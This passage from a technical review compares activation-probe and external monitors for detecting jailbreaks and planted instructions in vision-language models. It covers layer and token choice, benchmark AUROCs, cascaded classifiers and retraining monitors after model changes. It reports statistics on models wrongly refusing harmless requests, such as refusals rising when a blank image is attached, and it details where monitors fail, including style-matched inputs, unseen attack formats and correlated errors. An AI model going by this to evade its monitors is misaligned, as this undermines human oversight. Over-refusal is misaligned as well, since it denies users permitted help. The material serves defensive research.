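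The curves also suggested why images make jailbreaks easier. Direct harmful requests produced a strong refusal signal. The signal was weaker and peaked later in jailbreaks, and it peaked later still in those that included a generated image. Attacks with later peaks succeeded more often. Jiang and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra work of combining the image with the text, but they didn't intervene on the delay, so the delay could be a symptom of a successful attack rather than a cause.

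HiddenDetect was tested on two sets of text prompts and two sets of prompts with images. The last column gives the average for GradSafe, the best of the other detectors in the paper's main table.

| Model | XSTest, text | FigTxt, text | FigImg, images | MM-SafetyBench, images | Average | GradSafe average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.997 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
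| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.991 | 0.903 | 0.776 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.910 | 0.826 | 0.721 |

These AUROCs show that the final token holds a useful signal before the model writes anything, but the scores on images are probably too high because the benign images and the attacks came from different collections, as in the tests of JailDAM. XSTest is a stricter comparison because its safe prompts resemble unsafe ones, and HiddenDetect scored lower on it than on FigTxt. HiddenDetect also scored lower in later comparisons.

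Detection depended heavily on the choice of layers. In a separate test on FigImg, the AUROC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 with all but the chosen layers. But some of the unsafe examples used to choose the layers had the same formats as the test attacks, so detecting a new kind of attack might require a different range.

### Content, judgment and refusal

A probe at the final token might track what the input contains, how the model classifies it, or whether the model is about to refuse. A high test score doesn't show which one it tracks, because the three are usually correlated in ordinary data.

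*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding one direction to the activations of text-only models made them refuse harmless instructions. Other researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption using harmful instructions that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused.

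They compared activations at two positions in text-only models, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. When the model accepted a harmful instruction, its activations were close to those for other harmful instructions at the first position, but closer to those for other accepted instructions at the second. When it refused a harmless instruction, its activations were close to those for other harmless instructions at the first position and closer to those for other refused instructions at the second.

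Zhao, Huang and colleagues gave the models harmless instructions and asked them to answer "Certainly" or "No" to the added question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

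A detector based on the harmfulness signal caught some attacks that other methods missed. On prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, it was 75 percent accurate, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

Adding an image to a request can also change whether a model refuses it, even if the image is blank. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested 17 models, some both with and without reasoning, for 22 settings in all. The image clearly raised the models' overall willingness to refuse in 10 settings and lowered it in 7. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74.1 percent of the harmless requests with the image, up from 40.0 percent without it. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 29.3 percent of the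 harmful requests with the image, down from 61.8 percent.

Adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on harmless requests from 50.3 to 77.6 percent. The image had seemed to matter little for newer models in tests that used only harmful requests, where Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate rose only from 96.9 to 98.5 percent.

A blank image shifted an internal refusal signal before the answer began in three of the five models that Zhang, Feng and colleagues examined. A monitor that relies on such a signal could therefore raise more false alarms, or miss more attacks, when a user attaches an irrelevant picture. In most settings the image came after the request, so it could not affect the activations at the request's tokens. The shift would not affect a monitor reading those activations, but that monitor could not detect danger in the image.

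Models also often answer without refusing when the input contains harmful content. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that nine of ten models refused fewer than 26 percent of inputs that paired a harmful image with a benign request. Many of those answers may be appropriate, since describing a violent photograph is often harmless. But operators who want to block the photograph can't rely on a refusal signal to find it.

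| Case | Danger in the input? | Model judges it harmful? | Model refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, successful jailbreak | Yes | Yes, for some jailbreaks | No |
| Harmless request, wrongly refused | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Perceived hazard missed in SSU-Bench | Yes | No | Not tested |

A developer can separate the three by including such cases in the training and test data, labeled by whether the input is actually dangerous.

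### Which layers to read

Several studies point to the middle layers, though they use different kinds of evidence. In the SASA defense paper, *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) plotted the final token's activations in MiniGPT-v2-7B. Harmful and benign inputs separated most clearly around layer 15 and mixed again in deeper layers. The mixing may only be an artifact of plotting in two dimensions, since Wei and colleagues' probes stayed almost perfect in deep layers.

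Wang, Ma and colleagues also found that some attention heads in earlier layers were important for refusal. Each head is a unit that computes its own attention weights. Switching off five of these heads in LLaVA-1.5 raised the attack success rate by 59 percent on inputs the model had previously refused. The researchers conclude that the model may decide whether to refuse before it has fully combined the image and the request. SSU-Bench found that the judgment forms later, but its researchers asked the model to judge combined hazards, which takes more processing than refusing an openly harmful prompt.

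*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a defense at different depths. In LLaVA-OneVision, attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the defense acted on the middle layers (16 to 24), compared with 26.8 percent for early layers and 23.8 percent for late ones. In Qwen2.5-VL, the middle layers were also best, but by less than one percentage point. The best layers for changing a model's behavior may not be the best for detecting danger.

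Another option is to let the monitor choose. *PGuard* (2026), a monitor from Alibaba, reads several layers at every token position and learns how much weight to give each:

weight of layer i = exp(w · hᵢ) / sum of exp(w · hⱼ) over the chosen layers

Here hᵢ is the activation at layer i and w is a learned vector. PGuard sums the activations using these weights and classifies the result, so the mix of layers can differ between a visual token and the end of a request. On prompts with images, its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, was 0.741, compared with 0.638 for HiddenDetect. PGuard is also trained on far more safety data than HiddenDetect, which uses only a few examples, so the gap doesn't show how much the flexible choice of layers contributed.

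### Which tokens to read

A linear probe gives a score at every position it reads, and the monitor has to combine these scores into one decision. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists common ways to do this. Suppose a probe scores five tokens at 0, 0, 4, 0 and 1. The last-token score and the mean are both 1, and the maximum is 4. The highest average over any two neighboring tokens is 2, which still reflects the peak but is less sensitive to a single odd token. An attention probe learns which positions to weight most heavily.

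The final token is the natural place to check for danger before the answer starts, because it can carry information from the whole prompt and the monitor needs only one vector. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, reads this token at selected layers. A check there can miss hazards that earlier positions don't pass on, as the missed hazards in SSU-Bench show.

Taking a probe's maximum score over all tokens can catch a brief signal that never reaches the last token, but the developer should train the probe for that use. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, in text-only models, directions fitted at the last token always did worse when scored by their maximum over many tokens. It didn't test directions fitted to all the tokens, which might have done better.

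A monitor that reads while the model writes has a new last token at every step. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) found that maximum and average scores stayed stable throughout a text, while last-token scores did not. *PGuard* addresses this with versions that keep a running memory from token to token. On responses, these versions detected more than the version that classifies each token separately, and they added less than 2.4 percent to the response time of a 122-billion-parameter model.

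*ReasonEdit* (2026) found that image content dominated averages over the whole prompt in vision-language models, probably because visual tokens outnumber text tokens. Averaging the text and the image separately avoids this problem but still dilutes small hazards. The edited regions in SSU-Bench typically covered only 4 to 6 percent of the visual tokens.

For hazards that the models perceived and then missed, the evidence was nevertheless strongest in the visual tokens. The researchers knew which region they had edited, but a monitor would have to find it. The monitor would also need the request, since a red light is a hazard only if somebody wants to cross. It could read the visual tokens and the request's tokens together and learn which combinations are dangerous, or the developer could put the request before the image. No one has tried either approach on SSU-Bench.

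## How do the places compare on the same inputs, and is one enough?

We can't yet rank the places by detector scores, because researchers tested each detector on a different mix of attacks and harmless inputs. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct comparison by running detectors with different features on the same inputs. They also built a new detector that reads the language model.

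### Representational Contrastive Scoring

The new detector reads the last prompt token at one layer. To choose the layer, Hua and colleagues used 100 pairs of text prompts that are nearly identical except that one is harmful. In one pair, the user asks how to "snipe" the best deals on a shopping site, or how to snipe a person there. At each layer, they measured how well the activations separate the two groups in three ways:

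- The margin is the width of the gap that a linear boundary leaves between the groups.
- The silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a prompt's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other. If a is 2 and b is 5, the score is 0.6.
- The discriminative ratio is the distance between the two groups' centers divided by the average distance within a group.

When the three measures were put on a common scale and averaged, the best layers were 14 to 16 of 32 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 20 to 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The Qwen layers are close to where SSU-Bench found the handoff to the final token in the same model family. Across layers, the combined score correlated above 0.8 with detector performance. With unpaired prompts from ordinary collections, the method selected layers 16 to 20 in LLaVA, so a developer without carefully matched pairs can still use it.

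Next, a small network g compresses the 4,096 numbers at the chosen layer to 256. Its training minimizes

L = α · L_dataset + β · L_separation

L_dataset pulls examples from the same dataset together and pushes examples from different datasets apart, up to a set distance. L_separation pushes the average benign and average hostile vectors apart. Hua and colleagues set β to five times α. Detection got worse when they dropped either term.

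The last step scores the compressed vector z by comparing its distance to benign and hostile training examples. There are two versions. K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) computes

s = (distance to the 50th-nearest benign example) − (distance to the 50th-nearest hostile example)

Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) uses the nearest dataset of each kind instead:

s = (distance to the nearest benign dataset) − (distance to the nearest hostile dataset)

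It measures distance to a dataset with average μ and covariance matrix Σ as

D = √((z − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Mahalanobis distance accounts for the dataset's spread. Suppose a dataset has standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 in two uncorrelated directions. A point 2 units from the center has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it lies along the first direction and 4 if it lies along the second.

The subtraction matters when an input is harmless but unfamiliar. Suppose a medical scan is at distance 6 from the nearest benign dataset and 9 from the nearest hostile one, while a jailbreak is at distance 5 from the nearest benign dataset and 2 from the nearest hostile one. A one-class detector, which learns only from benign data, rates the scan as more suspicious because 6 is greater than 5. The contrastive score subtracts the hostile distance from the benign distance, giving −3 for the scan and 3 for the jailbreak,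 so it correctly rates the jailbreak as more suspicious.

Hua and colleagues justify the subtraction with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Under this lemma, the best possible detector for a given false positive rate compares how likely the input is among hostile inputs with how likely it is among benign ones. The difference in distances approximates the logarithm of the ratio of these two likelihoods. The accuracy of the approximation depends on how closely the training examples resemble later attacks.

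### The head-to-head test

Hua and colleagues first tried simpler, one-class versions of these scores on the test that Nian and colleagues had used for JailDAM. They trained the detectors on 414 harmless inputs from MM-Vet v2, then tested them on the rest of that collection mixed with attacks from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K. These detectors measured only the distance to benign examples and had no learned compression. Some used activations from layer 16 of LLaVA, and others used embeddings from FLAVA, a separate model that embeds images and text together.

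| Detector | Features | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.9550 |
| Nearest neighbors | FLAVA | 0.8867 |
| Mahalanobis distance | FLAVA | 0.9770 |
| Nearest neighbors | LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.9638 |
| Mahalanobis distance | LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.9936 |

LLaVA's own activations gave the best result, but the scoring method mattered about as much as the features. On FLAVA, switching from nearest neighbors to Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC by 0.090. Switching from FLAVA to LLaVA raised it by 0.077 with nearest neighbors and only 0.017 with Mahalanobis distance, so the Mahalanobis detector on FLAVA beat the nearest-neighbor detector on LLaVA.

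The table also doesn't compare LLaVA's encoder with its language model, because the features it sets against the language model's come from outside LLaVA. JailDAM runs a separate copy of CLIP on both the image and the request, and FLAVA isn't part of LLaVA. None of the detectors reads the patch vectors that go into LLaVA's connector or the visual tokens that come out of it. All the features compared can depend on the request.

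### Unfamiliar harmless inputs

In this test, the harmless inputs for training and testing came from the same collection, which makes the task much easier for a one-class detector. Hua and colleagues therefore trained JailDAM on MM-Vet again but added two new kinds of harmless input to the test: plain text instructions and medical images with questions. The AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706. JailDAM still caught 94.5 percent of the attacks, but the share of its alarms that were real fell from 94.9 to 56.9 percent.

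JailDAM flags inputs that its autoencoder reconstructs poorly. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for harmless medical inputs. Changing the threshold can't fully separate the medical inputs from the attacks, because their scores overlap.

For the main test of RCS, Hua and colleagues trained on 1,000 benign and 1,000 hostile inputs, some with images and some without. Much of the test data came from collections not used in training, including photographs taken by blind people and images with optimized pixel changes. For JailBreakV-28K, they trained on two types of attack and tested on a third, in which the harmful request is written in the image. The KCD and MCD results for LLaVA-1.6-7B are averages over 20 runs.

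| Detector | Features | AUROC | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | FLAVA | 0.617 | 37.6% | 18.0% |
| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with contrastive scoring | CLIP | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA, layers 16–29 | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| KCD | LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD | LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |

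MCD also did well on the other two models, with a best AUROC of 0.981 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.962 on InternVL3. Both versions failed on another set of attacks, which spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking turns, but learned to detect them from 5 to 10 examples.

At these thresholds, however, the detectors raise far too many false alarms for a large service. Hua and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold and expect the detection rate to stay high because the AUROC is high, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee this. If 1.4 percent of harmless inputs scored above every attack and the rest scored below every attack, the AUROC would be 0.986, the same as MCD's, yet the detector would catch no attacks at a false positive rate of 1 percent. MCD is unlikely to be that bad, but its detection rate at the stricter threshold can only be known by measuring it.

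### How much of the gain comes from the place?

Hua and colleagues conclude from the poor FLAVA results that a detector needs the protected model's internal activations. Their CLIP results are a reason to doubt this. Adding contrastive scoring to JailDAM raised its AUROC by 0.126 without using the language model, but it still scored 0.071 below MCD.

Part of that remaining gap comes from the learned compression. Without it, MCD on LLaVA's raw activations had an AUROC of 0.950, which is 0.036 below the full MCD and 0.035 above the contrastive JailDAM. The gap therefore shrinks by about half when neither detector uses the compression. The rest can't be attributed to place alone, because one detector uses autoencoders and the other uses distances.

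The choice of tokens had a larger effect than either. These are the AUROCs at the same layer of LLaVA with different ways of pooling:

| Tokens read at layer 16 | KCD | MCD |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| Average of last five tokens | 0.908 | 0.925 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.727 | 0.738 |

A researcher who compared averaged activations from the language model with CLIP embeddings would have concluded that CLIP was the better place.

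### Two more detectors

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, also read the last part of the system, but combined many layers. They trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish safe inputs from openly unsafe ones, using no jailbreaks. The probes turn each input into a list of probabilities, one per layer. An autoencoder trained on the lists from safe inputs then flags any input whose list it reconstructs poorly. The idea is that a jailbreak may hide the danger at the last layer but leave traces in earlier ones.

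On LLaVA-1.6-7B, Liang, Xu and colleagues' detector, an autoencoder that takes layer probabilities as input, had an average AUROC of 0.9999 over five attacks. HiddenDetect averaged 0.867, and the best detector that used only the model's inputs and outputs averaged 0.729. But some detectors that used the model's internals did poorly. GradSafe, which uses gradients, scored 0.056 on one attack, far below chance. When Liang, Xu and colleagues kept their autoencoder but replaced the layer probabilities with HiddenDetect's features, the average fell to between 0.63 and 0.81, depending on the model. Both versions used activations from the same language model, so the difference was in how the detector read them.

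This detector's final step is one-class, and changing the harmless inputs affected it too. With MM-Vet v2 as the harmless set, the detector's average AUROC on LLaVA fell to 0.980, which is still high. The threshold is a bigger problem. Liang, Xu and colleagues used a third collection of harmless inputs to set it at a rebuilding error of 0.075, but the harmless inputs in MM-Vet v2 had an average error of 0.107 and a maximum of 0.747. Those figures imply that at least 4.8 percent of them were above the threshold, and the true share is probably much larger.

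*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) got strong results without reading the protected model. It uses CLIP features of the image and the request, and trains on harmless pairs plus altered copies. Some copies have mismatched images and text, others have inserted phrases about harmful topics, and others have added role-play instructions. SelfGuard learns a score for each kind of change and adds the scores.

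They also ran one of the few tests with harmless inputs in the same style as the attacks. The attacks were harmful requests drawn as images, with varied fonts, sizes and colors. One version of the test used ordinary MM-Vet questions as the harmless inputs, and the other used harmless XSTest prompts drawn in the same way as the attacks.

| Detector | Features | AUROC, MM-Vet | AUROC, matched style |
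|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.810 | 0.170 |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA-1.6-13B | 0.967 | 0.592 |
| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.826 | 0.545 |
| SelfGuard | CLIP | 0.999 | 0.998 |

When harmless inputs and attacks were matched in style, JailDAM and HiddenDetect on the larger model scored close to chance. On the 7B model, HiddenDetect rated a harmless input as more dangerous than an attack 83 percent of the time, probably because XSTest's harmless prompts deliberately use alarming words. Many earlier scores for these detectors may therefore depend on differences in style between datasets.

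SelfGuard's score is surprisingly high for a detector built on CLIP, which is much worse at reading than a language model. The text that came with the images may explain this. Every harmless image had the instruction "Answer the question in the image," so if the attacks kept a different instruction, SelfGuard could have separated the groups without reading the images. Running the test again with one instruction for both groups would show whether it did.

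SelfGuard also did best on SIUO, a benchmark of combined hazards, with an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.657 for HiddenDetect on the 7B model and 0.585 for JailDAM. SelfGuard's weakness was harmless questions with words that sound dangerous. It raised false alarms on 18.3 percent of them, though the 7B HiddenDetect did so on 44.5 percent and JailDAM on 81.7 percent. So a detector outside the system can beat one inside it, at least when the two differ in method and training.

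A detector can also monitor several places at once. In *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ML-ATD monitors activations in the encoder, the connector and the language model.

### A fair comparison

None of these studies ran the same probe on the encoder, connector and language model of one system and compared the results on the same hostile inputs. Such a test wouldn't be hard to run on LLaVA-1.5, since one pass through the model produces all the activations. It would need the following:

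1. **The same labeled inputs at every place.** The label should describe the whole input, and researchers should report results separately for harmful pictures, text in images, altered pixels, planted instructions and combined hazards.
2. **Harmless inputs in the same style.** A page with a dangerous request needs a partner with a recipe in the same font and layout. An image with optimized pixel changes needs a partner with random changes of the same size. Requests should be worded alike in both groups.
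3. **The same family of probe.** A linear probe and a small MLP would be enough. Researchers should tune the penalty on large weights separately at each place, because encoder vectors and visual tokens differ in width and scale.
4. **The same pooling.** The encoder and connector have no last prompt token, so the main comparison should use only the visual positions at all three places. The last token should be a separate entry in the results.
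5. **Held-out attack families.** The probes should train on some families and be scored on others, with each family taking a turn as the unseen one.
6. **A fixed false positive rate.** Researchers should set each probe's threshold on separate harmless inputs, then report the detection rate.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks when the false positive rate must be low. In tests by Liang, Xu and colleagues, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.931 on one type of attack against LLaVA, but it caught only 12 percent of those attacks at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

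Measuring a low false positive rate also takes many harmless inputs. If a probe's true rate is 0.1 percent, the chance of no false alarms on n harmless inputs is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent only when n reaches about 3,000. JailDAM's original test had only 218 harmless inputs.

A last-token probe might beat an encoder probe because the language model has combined the image with the request, or only because the encoder probe has no information about the request. To separate these explanations, researchers can give the encoder probe a second vector, computed by running the request through the language model without the image. If the last-token probe still does better, the advantage comes from combining the image and request in the language model. Researchers should also train one probe on all the places together. If it does no better than the best single-place probe, a second monitor of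 the same kind adds nothing.

### What a second monitor adds

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1 percent) are hostile. A monitor that flags 90 percent of the hostile requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 8 percent of its alarms are real.

Now add a second monitor with the same rates, and assume that the two make errors independently. If the service flags a request when either monitor does, it misses only those that both miss:

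- Hostile requests caught: 1,000 × (1 − 0.1²) = 990
- False alarms: 999,000 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 19,880

If it flags a request only when both monitors do:

- Hostile requests caught: 1,000 × 0.9² = 810
- False alarms: 999,000 × 0.01² ≈ 100

Requiring both gives up 90 catches and removes 99 percent of the false alarms. About 89 percent of the alarms are then real.

Real monitors rarely make independent errors. Two probes trained on the same data may both mistake a kitchen knife for a weapon. If the connector is linear and keeps all the information, a probe before it and a probe after it can even be the same detector with different weights. Let ρ be the correlation between the two monitors' decisions within each group of requests. If each monitor flags a share p of a group, the share that both flag is

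p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

For harmless requests with ρ = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099 = 0.00109, about eleven times the 0.0001 for independent errors. The table uses the same ρ for hostile and harmless requests.

| Correlation | Either flags: caught | Either flags: false alarms | Both flag: caught | Both flag: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 19,880 | 810 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 981 | 18,891 | 819 | 1,089 |
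| 0.3 | 963 | 16,913 | 837 | 3,067 |
| 1 | 900 | 9,990 | 900 | 9,990 |

Even a weak correlation between two monitors' errors removes much of the benefit of requiring both to agree. A developer should measure this correlation on harmless traffic before relying on a second monitor. Attackers who know how a monitor works can weaken it, and those who target both together can make them miss the same requests.

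The calculation also assumes that both monitors can detect every kind of attack. Suppose half of the 1,000 hostile requests are harmful pictures and half are combined hazards like the blood sugar case. A monitor on the encoder catches 90 percent of the pictures but only 1 percent of the hazards, the rate at which it flags harmless inputs. A monitor on the last token catches 90 percent of each. If their errors are independent, requiring both monitors to flag a request catches about 410 of the hostile requests, while accepting a flag from either catches about 946. Requiring agreement makes sense only for the kinds of attack that both monitors can detect.

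### Monitoring in stages

Developers can also run monitors in sequence, so that the second, which needs more compute, inspects only what the first flags. Suppose the first monitor catches 99 percent of hostile requests but also flags 10 percent of harmless ones, and the second is the 90-percent monitor above. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 891 hostile requests and raises 999 false alarms. The second monitor alone would catch 900 and raise 9,990. Adding the first monitor therefore removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but catches 9 fewer hostile requests, and the second monitor has to process only about a tenth of all requests.

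Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, measured this trade-off at Anthropic, using text prompts that sought information about biological weapons. They give the average cost of a harmless request as

cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless requests that go on to the second stage. Costs below are a percentage of the computation used by the model that the monitor protects. Those for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because the true figures would reveal confidential details of the model.

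| Monitor | Added computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.1% | Below the smallest separate classifier |
| Linear probe, moving average over tokens | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Copy of the model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | About equal to the 25% classifier |
| Separate classifiers | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% | Better with size |

The two probes differ only in how they combine scores at test time. The better one uses the highest moving average along the prompt, so a short dangerous passage can produce a high score even in a long prompt.

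If this probe passes 5 percent of harmless requests to a classifier as large as the protected model, the two stages together use 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1 percent of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. In experiments by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, two-stage systems cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance, and sometimes did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers attribute this to uncorrelated errors, as in the example above.

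Anthropic later tested the approach on real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) started with a large classifier that reads the request and the reply together. They then updated it and added a first-stage classifier that used about a third as much compute and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. Together, these changes cut compute by a factor of 5.4, although the updated classifier alone accounted for a factor of 3. The first stage used 77 percent of the remaining compute because it still had to process all the traffic.

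Replacing that first stage with a linear probe therefore saved much more compute. The final system runs a probe first and then a combination of a probe and a separate classifier, and uses less than a fortieth of the original's compute. It flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier system. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also found that probes and separate classifiers pick up complementary signals, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

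*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design that Google uses for requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe has two thresholds. Requests below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model judges those in between. When the language model judged about 8 percent of requests, the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. In a separate result, a combination beat the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until Kramár and colleagues changed how the probes combined token scores. Hundreds of visual tokens create a similar problem in a vision-language model.

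All three studies tested text requests, so their error rates may not carry over to images. The argument that probes add little compute should carry over, because LLaVA computes the encoder, connector and language-model activations anyway. If a probe at each of these three places adds 0.1 percent to the compute, and together they send 5 percent of requests to a separate classifier that adds 25 percent, the total increase is 0.3 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.55 percent. Dropping two of the probes would save only 0.2 points.

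The order of the stages matters more than the number of probes. A first stage that clears requests limits what the system can catch, because later stages never inspect the requests it clears. If the encoder probe alone decides which requests get further checks, a combined hazard that uses an ordinary photograph will usually pass unchecked. An encoder probe can safely stop images early, but the decision to clear a request should wait for a monitor that also receives the text.

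## What changes when a component is replaced or the design differs?

Developers often swap in a newer language model, adopt a better encoder, or fine-tune existing parts. A probe's weights are only valid for activations like those in its training data, so each change can break some monitors and leave others unaffected. The table shows what happens in a design like LLaVA's when a developer changes one part and freezes the rest, except for any retraining the connector needs.

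| Change | Encoder monitor | Connector monitor | Language-model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New encoder | Retrain | Retrain | Retrain for images |
| New connector | Keep | Retrain | Retrain for images |
| New language model | Keep | Retrain | Retrain |
| Fine-tune the language model alone | Keep | Keep | Test again |
| Fine-tune all parts together | Test again | Test again | Test again |

Replacing the language model also breaks the connector monitor, because the new model takes different input vectors, often of a different width, and the developer has to train a new connector to produce them. "Retrain for images" means that the monitor needs retraining only for requests with images, because text-only requests never pass through the encoder or the connector and so produce the same activations as before.

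"Keep" means only that the monitor receives the same inputs. If the new language model can read smaller print than the old one, some images that used to be harmless become dangerous, so the monitor's training labels are out of date.

A monitor that runs outside the system avoids the problem of changed activations, but the developer has to run a second model on every request. JailDAM has its own copy of CLIP, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* is a separate model that judges text, images, video and audio directly. Its 7-billion-parameter version averaged 86.4 percent at detecting harmful prompts across the four types of input.

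### Rebuilding a monitor in a new model

*SALLIE*, a detector from researchers at the software company Intuit, shows how much of a monitor's design carries over from one model to another. It works in three steps:

1. Run about 45,000 benign and 20,000 hostile examples through the model, with text and images in the same collection, and save the last token's activation at every layer.
2. For a new input, find the k saved activations at each layer with the highest cosine similarity to it, and compute the share of them that are hostile.
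3. Average these shares over a range of layers, and flag the input if the average reaches a threshold.

With k = 3 and three layers, an input that has 3, 2 and 1 hostile examples among its neighbors at the respective layers gets hostile shares of 1, 0.67 and 0.33. The average is 0.67, so a threshold of 0.61 flags the input.

The detector has four settings: k, the layer range, the threshold, and whether to compress the activations first. Text and images each have their own settings. The researchers compared three ways of choosing them for a new model. The "shared" version uses settings chosen on two models, one of which may be the new model. The "threshold-only" version keeps those settings but picks a new threshold for each model. The "fully calibrated" version chooses all four settings again. In each case they aimed for the fewest missed attacks with a false positive rate of at most 0.1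 percent on validation data.

All three versions rebuild the collection of saved activations in the new model, so even the shared version can't be carried over unchanged. Developers can do this without labeling new examples only if they kept the original labeled ones.

The table gives F1 scores on test data. The researchers chose the shared settings using Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, and kept Gemma-4 out of that choice.

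| Model | Images, shared | Images, threshold only | Images, full | Text, shared | Text, threshold only | Text, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 E2B | 0.68 | 0.98 | – | 0.62 | 0.79 | – |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The thresholds explain most of the pattern for images. The shared threshold was 0.90 because it had to meet the false-positive limit on both Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5. Gemma-3 needed a threshold that high, but Phi-3.5 needed only 0.68 and Gemma-4 only 0.61, so at 0.90 the detector missed many attacks on those two models. With its own threshold, the Gemma-4 detector caught 623 of 646 hostile images and flagged 3 of 460 harmless ones. The layers and the number of neighbors carried over well.

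On Gemma-3, a new threshold made no difference because the old one already suited the model. The score rose only when the researchers also stopped compressing the activations and used just the second half of the layers. On SmolVLM2, no settings raised the image score above 0.44. The researchers suggest that differences in safety training may affect how clearly a model represents danger, but the models also differ in size, architecture and data.

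Calibrating more settings can also make a detector worse. For images on Phi-3.5, the full search produced a threshold of only 0.06. This met the 0.1 percent limit on the validation data, but the detector flagged 10.7 percent of the harmless test images. The threshold-only version flagged none of the 460, though with so few images the true rate could be as high as 0.8 percent.

The high image scores may partly reflect differences in style, because the harmless test images came from general question-answering collections, while many attacks were text drawn in images. In the text test, where the prompt injections had harmless counterparts from the same sources, Gemma-4 reached only 0.79.

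An overall score can also hide a complete failure on one kind of attack. After full calibration, the Gemma-3 detector missed all 140 images from a source called Astra, while the Phi-3.5 detector missed none. These images contained planted instructions in a visual format that wasn't in the training data. The same Gemma-3 detector missed only about 1 percent of the planted instructions in another collection, VPI-Bench. When the researchers averaged activations over all tokens instead of reading the last one, the Gemma-3 detector missed only 24 percent of the Astra images, so evidence of these attacks was present in the model.

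A developer who replaced Phi-3.5 with Gemma-3 would see the image F1 fall from 0.96 to 0.83, which might look acceptable. They would have to test each source of attacks separately to find out that every attack from one source now got through.

A retrained monitor's performance also depends partly on chance. In three training runs on Gemma-3 that differed only in random seed, the nearest-neighbor version of Representational Contrastive Scoring had F1 scores on text of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32.

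### Moving a monitor with a learned map

A developer without the old training data could try to transfer the existing probe to the new model by learning how the old model's activations correspond to the new model's.

One method needs no trained map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors:

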